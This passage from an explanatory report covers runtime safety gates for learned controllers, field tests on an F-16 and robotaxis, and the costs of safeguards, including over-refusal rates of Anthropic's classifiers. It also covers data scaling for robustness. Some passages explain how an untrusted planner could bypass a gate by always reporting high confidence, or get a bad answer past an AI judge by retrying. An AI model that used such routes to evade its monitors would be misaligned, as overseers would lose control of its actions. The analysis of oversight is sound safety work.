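In Wan and colleagues' solution, the gate certifies a set of actions without relying on the planner's claims about them. The machine carries out a proposed action only if it belongs to the set. The gate now makes an error if the set contains any unsafe action, so further proposals do not give it new chances to make one.

Wan and colleagues prove that, at each decision, the probability that the worst possible planner can get an unsafe action carried out equals the probability that the set contains one. Limiting this probability is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a guarantee that covers every planner. An action counts as unsafe if it might break a limit or leave the fallback unable to recover. Such an action may turn out to be harmless, so the condition is sufficient to prevent accidents but not strictly necessary.

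The gate constructs the set by working out which states are compatible with its measurements and certifying only the actions that are safe in all of them. If the warehouse robot's clearance could be anywhere between 0.8 and 1.1 m, the gate certifies speeds up to 1.04 m/s and rejects 1.2 m/s every time the planner proposes it. The range of states has to cover all the measured quantities together, because if a gate uses separate 95% intervals for 13 independent quantities, the chance that all 13 contain the true values is only 51%.

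The probability of a safety violation at any point during a run is then at most

Γ + Σ ε_t + η

Γ is the probability that the true state ever falls outside the estimated range. Each ε_t is the probability that, at step t, the gate certifies an action that is not safe across that range. The last term, η, covers the remaining risk in the design, including failure of the fallback. If the gate uses a correct, deterministic calculation, every ε_t is zero. In that case, with Γ = 0.5% and η = 0.1%, the risk for the whole run is at most 0.6%. If the gate instead allows a 0.1% risk at each step, those risks alone add up to 100% after 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds at ten decisions a second, and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

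The guarantee also requires that the planner cannot bypass the gate. If the planner controls the motors directly in 2% of cases, the risk is at least 2% of the rate at which it would choose unsafe actions. A bypass can also be indirect. If the gate skips its check whenever the planner reports high confidence, a faulty planner can disable the gate by always reporting high confidence. Using the planner's suggestions to narrow the certified set is harmless, because this can only remove actions.

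A worse planner does not weaken the guarantee, but the gate rejects more of its proposals and the machine spends more time under the fallback. Developers can freely replace only the planner. In many robots, a learned vision system supplies the distances that the gate uses. A new vision system can change Γ, so developers have to repeat that part of the safety argument.

### When the measurements are ambiguous

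Some situations require different actions but look much the same to the sensors. Suppose a robot's camera shows a dark patch that may be a shadow or a hole. Driving on is safe in the first case and unsafe in the second. Wan and colleagues prove that any gate in such a situation is subject to

r + b + δ ≥ 1

Here r is the permitted risk, the probability that the gate certifies an unsafe action when there is a hole. The loss of usefulness, b, is the probability that the gate forbids driving on when there is only a shadow. The quantity δ measures how well the sensors distinguish the two cases, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

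When there is a hole, the gate may let the robot drive on with probability at most r. The gate's decision depends only on the measurements, so replacing the hole with a shadow can change the probability of any decision by at most δ. The gate therefore lets the robot cross a shadow with probability at most r + δ.

With r = 0.01 and δ = 0.2, the robot can cross a harmless shadow at most 21% of the time. A δ of 0.2 means that, if shadows and holes are equally common, the best possible test identifies them correctly 60% of the time. Better sensors that increased δ to 0.9 would raise the limit to 91%. If the sensors cannot distinguish shadows from holes at all, the limit is 1%, no matter how long the robot looks.

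A more capable planner cannot remove this limit, but engineers can sometimes avoid the situation. They may be able to show in advance that the operating domain contains no holes, or the robot may be able to steer around every dark patch, which is safe whether or not the patch is a hole. If neither is possible, the gate has to use the fallback. Wan and colleagues' work is purely mathematical, so it does not measure how often real machines encounter such ambiguities.

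### A test on a fighter jet

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a filter based on control barrier functions on a modified F-16. A human pilot took the place of the untrusted controller and deliberately tried to break the limits. The fallback was a level 180-degree turn. The filter used a simplified model of the aircraft to predict this turn from the current state, and recorded the smallest safety margin, h, that the aircraft would have along the way. It then mixed the two sets of commands:

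command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × fallback, with λ = exp(−c × h)

When h is large, λ is close to zero and the pilot has almost full control. When h reaches zero, λ is 1 and the fallback has full control. The constant c sets how early the filter intervenes. With c = 1, the fallback has a weight of 14% at h = 2 and 90% at h = 0.1.

The team flew 14 test scenarios in September 2024. In one, the filter kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to climb and then dive past these limits. In others, it kept the aircraft out of a restricted area that the pilot repeatedly turned towards. Only acceleration exceeded its limit, briefly and by fractions of a g, the acceleration due to gravity. The software enforced this limit only by capping the command, and the real aircraft responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed.

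The filter also had drawbacks. It started to intervene well above the minimum altitude, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing towards a limit. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bobbing by giving the fallback more control, but they wanted to leave the pilot some authority.

These flights are good evidence that the method can run on a real, fast machine, but weaker evidence for the guarantee, which applies to a model that treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind. Even if the 14 scenarios were a random sample of flights, 14 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 19%. No learned controller flew the aircraft in these tests, though the mathematics is the same whether a pilot or a neural network is flying.

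### A test in simulated driving

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, tested gates on a learned driving system in a simulator. They recorded the car's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present, so that the car behaved as if it had missed the obstacle. The gate had its own detector, a conventional geometric algorithm that uses laser measurements and is guaranteed to find any obstacle tall enough for its distance from the car. The gate stopped the car if it found an obstacle that the learned system had missed.

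Bansal and colleagues also tested a second version of the gate, which used the learned system's estimate of the lane boundaries. This version released the accelerator instead of braking when an obstacle was in a neighbouring lane. The researchers ran each combination ten times.

| | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
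| With gate | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With gate and lane estimate | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The gate prevented every collision, but without the lane estimate it also stopped the car in nine of ten runs where the obstacle was not in the car's way. Adding the lane estimate removed most of these stops, but the car still took about 15 seconds to complete the route, compared with 10.5 without a gate. In a separate simulation, the gate sent the obstacle's position to the planner so that it could plan a new route, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

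Safety standards normally forbid a gate from relying on unverified learned outputs. Bansal and colleagues prove that using the lane estimate does not weaken the protection against missed obstacles if the estimate is correct. If both lane and obstacle detection fail, the second version, which uses the lane estimate, is riskier than the first. Joint failure deserves more attention than they give it, because the same neural network produced both outputs in their experiment and an unfamiliar scene could affect both at once.

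The experiment also assumed working sensors and stationary obstacles. The absence of collisions was expected, because the researchers introduced the fault that the gate was built to catch. The gate's performance depended heavily on knowing which obstacles mattered, which is a more informative finding.

### Tasks with no definition of safe, or no safe fallback

A gate enforces only the requirements that engineers have written down. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) simulated highway driving and made a planner issue faulty commands that were safe for the moment but would make the car skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted zone or run out of fuel. A Simplex gate that checked only driving safety detected none of these faults in 108 runs. The car completed its mission in 44% of runs, the same as with no gate. When Tsai and Hariri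 added rules for checkpoints, zones and fuel, and checked the predicted journey against them, the success rate rose to 73%.

Those missing rules were easy to express because they concerned positions and quantities. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, note that safety requirements refer to objects and the relations between them, whereas a neural network receives pixels. The necessary translation between the two is often incomplete in open surroundings. They therefore recommend that large models propose plans in an explicit form that conventional software can check.

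For many uses of language models, no complete set of checks exists. A program can compare a drug dose in a chatbot's answer with the permitted maximum, but no formula defines good medical advice for a particular patient. Developers can use a second model to judge the answers, but that judge is a statistical monitor with its own error rate, so the retry calculation applies. If the judge wrongly accepts 5% of bad answers and its errors are independent, a chatbot that produces only bad answers has a 92% chance of getting one accepted within fifty attempts.

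The method also needs a fallback that is safe in the situation where it takes over. A warehouse robot can usually stop, but an aircraft cannot, so the F-16 needed a turn instead. A car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a crash. If a medical system withholds an answer, the patient goes untreated until someone else provides one. If the fallback is a person, the recovery region has to allow for the time they need to take over. If a driver takes five seconds to respond, a car travelling at 30 m/s covers 150 m in that time, so the gate would have to detect the danger at least 150 m ahead, plus the braking distance.

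## What do runtime safeguards cost in use?

A runtime safeguard has drawbacks even when it works as designed. Tests on a single machine reveal only some of these drawbacks, because others appear when thousands of machines share the same staff.

### Needless interventions

On a real road, needless stops like those in Bansal and colleagues' simulation would be unpleasant for passengers and might cause rear-end collisions. Because most alarms about rare events are false, developers may be tempted to weaken the safeguard or switch it off.

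Uber did this with its self-driving test cars. On 18 March 2018, one of them killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigated the crash, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and did not correctly predict her path. It recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact.

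The NTSB's preliminary report of May 2018 states that Uber had disabled emergency braking while the car was under computer control, to reduce the potential for erratic behaviour. Uber relied on the operator in the driving seat to brake. According to the final report of 2019, the software waited one second before responding to an emergency it had detected, because Uber's developers were concerned about false alarms. At 40 mph, a car travels about 18 metres in that time. The operator was looking at her phone, and the system alerted her only 0.2 seconds before impact.

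Uber had also turned off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, but this was mainly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's inadequate risk management as a contributing factor. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay. A safeguard's false-alarm rate therefore affects safety as well as comfort, because it influences whether developers leave the safeguard on. Giving the task to a person reduces false alarms only if that person is paying attention.

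### How remote staff assist a robotaxi

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, also relies on people, but they work remotely and respond only to requests. Waymo describes the process in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). When the driving software classifies a situation as ambiguous, it sends a request to a remote agent. The agent answers a question or suggests a path around an obstacle, which the software may or may not follow. The agent then returns to a shared pool to take the next request from any car. Answers take seconds on average, and the software resolves most requests itself before an answer arrives.

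This arrangement needs few people. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. But remote advice is too slow for avoiding a collision, and Waymo does not intend it for that purpose. A signal takes about 0.15 seconds to travel one way between a car and an agent in the United States, or 0.25 seconds if the agent is abroad, and the agent also needs time to understand the scene.

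Remote agents also make mistakes, as one did about a stopped school bus. It is unknown how much the cars depend on these agents. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies he asked refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. In some cases, a car also requests confirmation from a remote agent and waits for the answer. *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution during early deployment, and that they had worked well in smaller outages.

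Most crossings went well, and the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that requests for confirmation began to rise far above their usual volume at about 5 pm. Agents took longer to respond, and some cars waited for them at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still off.

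Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, so the total overstates the effect of the confirmation checks. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. It also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it probably mistook the number of stops for the number of cars.

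Much of the burden fell on the city. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire. One public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers, who were already handling about 40% more calls than usual, spent two hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. One employee was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The agency considers its list incomplete because staff had more urgent work than recording incidents.

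Suspending the service did not clear the streets at once. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped offering rides. A car that needs help to move still needs it after the company stops taking passengers, so a suspension works best before a backlog forms.

Experts disagreed at first about the cause. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported a suspicion that the cars had lost their mobile connection to the remote staff. In a later filing, Waymo instead attributed the problem to the volume of requests. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, had given Fortune a similar explanation soon after the event. He called it an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, since Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He thought the company should have suspended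 service as soon as its cars started having trouble.

Power cuts are foreseeable in California, although Waymo described the combination of circumstances as novel. There had also been a warning about the hotline. SFMTA reports that during an emergency on 8 June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo without getting an effective response.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, so that cars there treat dark signals as part of an outage and send fewer requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives said they had improved training for hotline staff and introduced a system for handling urgent problems first. According to SFCTA, they declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars or say when they would increase capacity.

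### Why a shared fallback can fail everywhere at once

An example with invented numbers shows why a pool of staff can seem large enough until a blackout. Suppose ten agents each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 requests a minute. They serve 600 cars that each send an average of one request an hour, or 10 requests a minute in total. If the cars run into difficulties independently, more than 20 requests will arrive in only about one minute out of 600, so the agents nearly always keep up.

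Suppose a blackout affects 300 of the cars, and each one reaches a dark signal and asks for confirmation after every three minutes of driving. If no car had to wait for an agent, they would send about 86 requests a minute. The agents can answer only 20 a minute, even if they ignore the rest of the fleet, so each car gets an answer once every 15 minutes. It drives for three of those minutes and stands still for the other 12. At any moment, about 240 of the 300 cars are stationary, although nothing is wrong with any single car or agent.

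The calculation for ordinary days assumes that requests are independent, so it fails in a blackout, when many arrive at once. It would also fail in any other event where many cars running the same software meet the same unfamiliar scene. Adding cars does not average out this risk, because the event affects the new cars too.

The company could add staff, but it would need about 43 agents instead of the usual ten, and most would have little to do on other days. Reducing the requests is cheaper. If each car requested confirmation at only one dark signal in ten, the 300 cars would send about 10 requests a minute, and the original ten agents could answer them all. Waymo's blackout marking works this way, using information from outside the car so that a dark signal is treated as expected.

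The drawback is that people check fewer crossings. The loss of safety depends on how often agents used to correct the cars at dark signals, which Waymo does not publish. The change also addresses only one type of event. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that because Waymo responded poorly to a blackout, regulators should require proof that it can handle an earthquake.

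Real queues can be worse than this example because stationary cars block each other. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others during the blackout. An agent who answers requests in order of arrival may advise a car that cannot move until the one ahead of it does. Smith speculates that poor handling of the queue could have made delays much longer than the shortage of agents alone would have.

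### Lost service

Narrowing the operating domain reduces the service an operator can offer its customers. Waymo narrowed its domain in 2026 after its cars drove into closed construction zones on freeways. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 such events. Six occurred in Phoenix in April, when cars passed ramp-closure signs, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

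Waymo restricted freeway driving after the April events until it had improved the cars' information about closures. It restricted freeway driving again after the May events, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles, every one it had that could drive on freeways without a person inside to take over. New software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car down if it might be in one. Passengers had no freeway service for about five weeks, until it began to return on 25 June, but the cars continued to serve ordinary streets.

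The new software did not solve the problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo released another update on 6 November, and Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that three more cars entered closed lanes a few days later. None of these 11 events caused a collision or an injury. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

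Waymo then stopped freeway rides throughout the United States. According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, it had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. A second recall over closed lanes covered 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November, Waymo was staying off freeways as a temporary remedy while it worked on a permanent one.

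A ban on freeways has a clear advantage over the software updates because it does not require a car to recognise a construction zone. The car only has to identify freeways, which it can do from a map. Weather restrictions are harder to apply because conditions change. Waymo used them as a temporary remedy in another recall, over flooded roads. According to a recall notice from NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, the company had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April 2026.

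Withdrawing a service can also make people less safe. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If a similar advantage holds on freeways, passengers who take human-driven cars instead face a higher risk of a crash. But the figure covers all of Waymo's driverless miles, so it does not show how the cars compare with human drivers on freeways. It also does not measure the danger to construction workers when a car enters a closed lane at speed.

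### Computation and wrongful refusals in language models

Safeguards for language models have similar drawbacks, though these are easier to measure. A developer can add classifiers, which are smaller models that check the user's request, the main model's answer or both, and block exchanges that seem dangerous. Each check uses computation, and the classifiers also block some harmless requests.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has developed classifiers that screen for information about weapons of mass destruction. It trains these "constitutional classifiers" on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. An early prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computation for practical use. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that an improved version increased the computation needed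 to run the model by 23.7%. It also raised the share of refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 extra refusals per million conversations.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced both refusals of ordinary traffic and the additional computation. Their system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and Anthropic put the additional computation at about 1%. Most of the saving in computation comes from checking in two stages. A classifier that needs little computation screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. If the second classifier needed half as much computation as the main model, running it on every exchange would add 50%, but running it on one exchange in fifty would add only 1%, plus the small amount for the first stage. The first stage can make this saving even with many false alarms, since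 the second can still approve harmless exchanges. But a dangerous exchange that the first stage misses never reaches the second.

The lightweight classifier can also avoid processing the text again by applying a simple formula to internal numbers the main model has already computed.

Some users may be refused far more often than the average rate of 0.05%. If all the wrongful refusals fell on the 1% of conversations about biology or chemistry, the rate in those conversations would be 5%. Students and researchers in these subjects could then meet refusals regularly while most users never saw one. The figures are also for classifiers that detect a narrow range of forbidden content, such as weapons information. A safeguard against wrong answers in general would have to judge every subject, and these figures do not show that it would be as accurate or need as little computation.

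## Does more training data make a system less brittle?

Runtime safeguards limit the harm when a learned system fails, but they do not make the system less brittle. The most obvious way to do that is to train it on more data. A larger dataset covers more kinds of situation, so the system should encounter fewer unfamiliar inputs in use. Researchers measure this benefit with scaling laws, formulas that describe how performance changes with the amount of data, the size of the model or the computation used for training.

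### How to read a scaling law

Many scaling laws are power laws with a constant added:

loss = (D/n)^η + δ

The loss measures how bad a model's answers are, and n is the number of training examples. D and η are constants, and a larger η means the loss falls faster as the data grow. The constant δ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited data, for example because some labels are wrong. A scaling law for robustness uses the loss on shifted or altered inputs instead of on an ordinary test.

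Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, found that a text search model's loss on unfamiliar collections fell as training data grew, closely following a power law. Such models turn queries and passages into lists of numbers and rank the passages by how well the numbers match. The researchers trained the same model on between 30,000 and 480,000 pairs of queries and relevant passages, then tested it on 18 collections from other subjects and tasks. A parallel experiment in Chinese gave the same pattern. Extra data improved robustness more than ordinary performance, whereas a larger model did more for ordinary performance.

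Further data can lower the loss only as far as the floor, δ. For models that had also been trained on deceptively altered documents, Liu and colleagues measured the loss on such documents and obtained D = 2,810, η = 0.80 and δ = 0.07. With these values, the formula gives a loss of 0.22 with 30,000 pairs and 0.086 with 480,000. A further tenfold increase, to 4.8 million pairs, would lower it only to 0.073. The first increase removes 61% of the loss, while the second removes only 16% of the remainder because most of that remainder is the floor.

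### Image recognition

More data brought smaller gains in a study of altered images. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 existing models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The test used six kinds of altered image, including pictures with shifted colours, patterns of shapes laid over the object, added noise or a different background. The attack success rate is the share of images that a model classified correctly at first and misclassified after the alteration. On average it followed a logarithmic law:

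attack success rate (%) = 55.5 − 3.16 × log₁₀(number of training images)

Each tenfold increase in data lowers the rate by about 3.2 percentage points. A tenfold increase in model size lowers it by 13.4 points, according to a similar formula.

The table shows what the data formula implies if 1,000 images cost $1, an invented price.

| Training images | Attack success rate | Total cost | Cost of each point gained since the previous row |
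|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 33.4% | $10,000 | |
| 100 million | 30.3% | $100,000 | $28,000 |
| 1 billion | 27.1% | $1 million | $280,000 |
| 10 billion | 23.9% | $10 million | $2.8 million |

In each row, lowering the rate by another point costs ten times as much as in the row above. A developer with a billion images would need about 1.5 trillion to lower the rate by ten points, at a cost of $1.5 billion.

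Even this estimate may be too optimistic, because the larger models in the study usually had more training data as well. When Zimmerli and colleagues separated the two effects, a tenfold increase in data lowered the rate by only 0.46 points, compared with 12.5 points for model size. But the models also differed in design and data quality, which makes the separation unreliable. Two MetaCLIP models of the same size offer a cleaner comparison. The one trained on 400 million images had an attack success rate of 27.1%, and the one trained on 2.5 billion had 24.3%. This is equivalent to a drop of 3.5 points for a tenfold increase in data, close to the original estimate. Under the densest pattern of shapes, however, the model with more data did worse (72.7% against 69.0%).

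The choice of images can matter more than their number. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million selected images, and attacks on it succeeded 10.3% of the time. The best SigLIP models, one of which is about the same size, were trained on roughly 155 times as many images and were slightly less robust.

### Why data helps with some changes more than others

The two studies seem to disagree about whether data or model size does more for robustness, probably in part because they were designed differently. Liu and colleagues changed one factor at a time and started with only 30,000 examples, a size at which added data helps a lot under a power law. Zimmerli and colleagues compared finished models that differed in many ways and were all trained on over a million images.

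More data helps most when the larger collection contains examples that resemble the shifted inputs. In the image study, as training data grew, the attack success rate fell much more steeply for paintings, sketches and embroidery than for photographs with noise or blur. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that large collections already include many artistic pictures but few artificially damaged ones. If so, a developer could collect billions more ordinary photographs and still have a model that fails on noisy ones.

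An attacker makes the problem harder by searching for whatever weaknesses remain. Liu and colleagues tested search-ranking models with an attack that replaces important words in a document with synonyms to push it up the ranking. With standard training, robustness to the attack tended to improve with more data, but it fluctuated too much to fit a scaling law. Robustness followed a scaling law closely only after the models had trained on attacked documents. Ordinary text contains few examples of such manipulation, so adding more of it does not reliably remove the weaknesses that the attack exploits.

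The alterations in the image study were milder because the researchers applied the same ones to every model instead of searching for each model's weaknesses. They did not test attacks that use a model's internal calculations to find the most damaging change, so their scaling law may overstate how much more data helps against a determined attacker.

### Driving

Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) is the largest published study of this kind for driving. It used 447,000 hours of recordings covering 5.6 million miles of human driving. The models take in five seconds of road users' movements, the road layout and the traffic lights, and predict how eight of those road users, including the car itself, will move over the next 11 seconds.

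Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, using seven fixed budgets of computation. Within a budget, a larger model can process fewer examples, so each budget has a best combination of model size and number of examples. The best model size grew in proportion to C^0.63 and the best number of examples to C^0.44, where C is the computation. With ten times the computation, a developer should make the model about 4.3 times as large and use about 2.8 times as many examples. The team writes that model size should grow 1.5 times as fast as data, rounding up the ratio of the exponents, which is about 1.4.

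The best driving models were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same amount of computation, and needed more data for their size. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so a model has to see a lot of it to learn less common manoeuvres.

A model that predicts recorded traffic well may still drive badly, because a small mistake can lead the car into situations that were not in the recording. The researchers therefore ran closed-loop tests as well, in which the model controlled a simulated car for 30 seconds and some of the simulated traffic reacted to it. A run counted as a failure if the car collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures decreased steadily as training computation increased.

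The result is encouraging, but the researchers increased model size and data together, so it does not show what more data alone would achieve. The failure count also combines collisions with harmless differences in pace. A formula with a floor fitted all the results better than one without. The floor may reflect real unpredictability in traffic or limits of the study, such as overlapping recordings and the simplified description of each scene. The study could not distinguish these explanations.

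In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model to imitate recorded drivers, using up to 80,000 nine-second scenes, to examine what it learns as its data grow. Its driving improved little after about 20,000 scenes. Those 20,000 scenes total only 50 hours of driving, so the plateau may be due more to this particular model than to a general limit on the value of data.

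Jeon and colleagues trained a simple formula to read the model's predictions of other vehicles' movements from its internal numbers. With more training data, the model became better at ignoring distant vehicles that did not matter. But before collisions in the simulator, the dangerous vehicle showed up clearly in these numbers only in the last second, too late for the model to avoid it. When the researchers altered or corrected the model's prediction about another vehicle, its planned path changed appropriately in 36 of 59 cases. So the model could often plan around a danger, but extra data had not taught it to detect the danger early enough.

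### What more data costs

The cost of collection depends on how much of each recording is useful. If an hour of driving cost $50 for the car and driver, Waymo's 447,000 hours would have cost about $22 million, and ten times as many about $220 million. Recordings of other road users are cheaper because every trip captures them anyway. Baniodeh and colleagues estimate that ten miles driven by observed vehicles are as useful for training as two to three miles driven by the recording car. But all their observations came from Waymo's own cars, so footage from elsewhere may be less useful.

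Motion prediction needs little manual labelling, since the correct answer is whatever the road users did next, but other tasks, such as search, do need it. Liu and colleagues put the cost of a labelled search pair at about $0.60, so their 480,000 pairs would cost $288,000 and ten times as many would cost $2.9 million. Using language models to write the queries can reduce this expense. In the same study, models trained on generated queries were nearly as robust as those trained on human-labelled pairs.

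Training the same model on ten times as many examples takes ten times the computation. If the developer also enlarges the model as the Waymo study recommends, to about 27 times its original size, training takes roughly 200 times the computation. Enlarging the model, unlike adding data, also increases the computation needed for every decision it makes in use. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes reducing that computation by using large "teacher" models to train smaller "student" models that run in the car.

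Spending more on a larger model also leaves less money for data. Liu and colleagues calculated that, with budgets of $5,000 and $10,000, a larger model helped at first but eventually left too little money for data, and robustness declined before ordinary performance did. They estimate that improving both robustness and ordinary performance by 10% over a leading search model would take a model 25 times larger and ten times the data. This estimate is rough because they derived it from models about a hundred times smaller than the one they wanted to improve.

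### How many rare events does a random sample contain?

A random sample of n miles contains on average n × p examples of an event that occurs with probability p per mile. The chance that it contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). Waymo's 5.6 million miles would contain five or six examples of an event that happens once in a million miles. For an event that happens once in ten million miles, the chance that they contain none is 57%.

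Rare hazards matter because there are many kinds of them. Suppose 1,000 different hazards each occur once in ten million miles. A car would meet one of them every 10,000 miles on average, yet 5.6 million miles of recordings would miss about 570 of them. Ten times as much data, or 56 million miles, would miss only about four. But if another 1,000 hazards each occur once in a billion miles, those 56 million miles would still miss about 945 of them.

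A system can rarely learn to handle an event from one example. Waymo's driverless cars covered about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, they would need five years to record 1,000 examples of an event that occurs once in a million miles. Those examples would also remain a tiny share of the data, so training that minimises the average error would give them little weight.

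If people have to label everything to find the rare cases, each one costs the price of a label divided by the event's frequency. At $0.60 per label, one example of a query that makes up one in 100,000 costs $60,000. Developers can avoid much of this expense by searching for particular cases or simulating them. Waymo uses simulation because it considers it impossible to find every unusual case on the road.

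### How many miles show that a failure is rare?

Rare events are also a problem for testing. Suppose a car has driven n miles without a failure, and its developer wants to claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p per mile. The claim is justified if a car with a failure rate of p would have had only a 5% chance of getting that far:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p

To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million miles, a car has to drive about three million miles without one. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

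Kalra and Paddock (2016), two researchers at RAND, a US research institute, applied this calculation to self-driving cars in *Driving to safety*. They started from the death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving before releasing them.

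By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up from just over 220 million at the end of March, so it must have passed 275 million in early July. It was already carrying passengers for most of this distance, so most of the evidence came after release. The 275-million-mile threshold also assumes no deaths, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million miles. If Waymo's death rate matched that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would require about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or more than 40 years at Waymo's pace in mid-2026. Waymo also changes its software over time, so the total combines the records of many versions.

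Comparing rates of more common events takes much less driving. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, compared with about 58 for average human drivers over the same distance, a difference far too large to be chance. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study that compared crashes in general using only about 50 million miles of driving. The study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

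These results apply only to the conditions the cars drove in. The cities in Waymo's comparison get little or no snow, so the 271 million miles provide almost no evidence of how the cars would handle it.

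## Does it help to make the training data more realistic?

Developers can try to match the training data to the conditions in which a system will be used, instead of simply collecting more data. "Realistic" can mean three things. Coverage means that the training data include every condition in which the system will work, such as night, rain and city traffic. Frequency means that each condition is as common in the training data as in use. Fidelity means that each example looks and behaves like the real thing, so a camera recording has higher fidelity than a crude computer drawing.

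These aims can conflict. Data that matches real-world frequencies contains very few rare hazards, whereas a simulator can produce as many as the developer wants, but they are usually less realistic.

### Why was CLIP so robust?

The claim that varied data matter more than large amounts of data is based largely on experiments with CLIP, which learned from 400 million images and their accompanying text from the web. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and chooses the best match. On a new ImageNet test set collected in 2019, most models trained on ImageNet lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy, while CLIP lost 6.

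CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues examined five possible causes of its robustness.

| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | Earlier studies trained models on random parts of the same collection | Accuracy changed, but effective robustness did not |
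| Captions in training | One model learned from captions and another from class labels, using the same 463,622 ImageNet pictures | Similar effective robustness, far below CLIP's |
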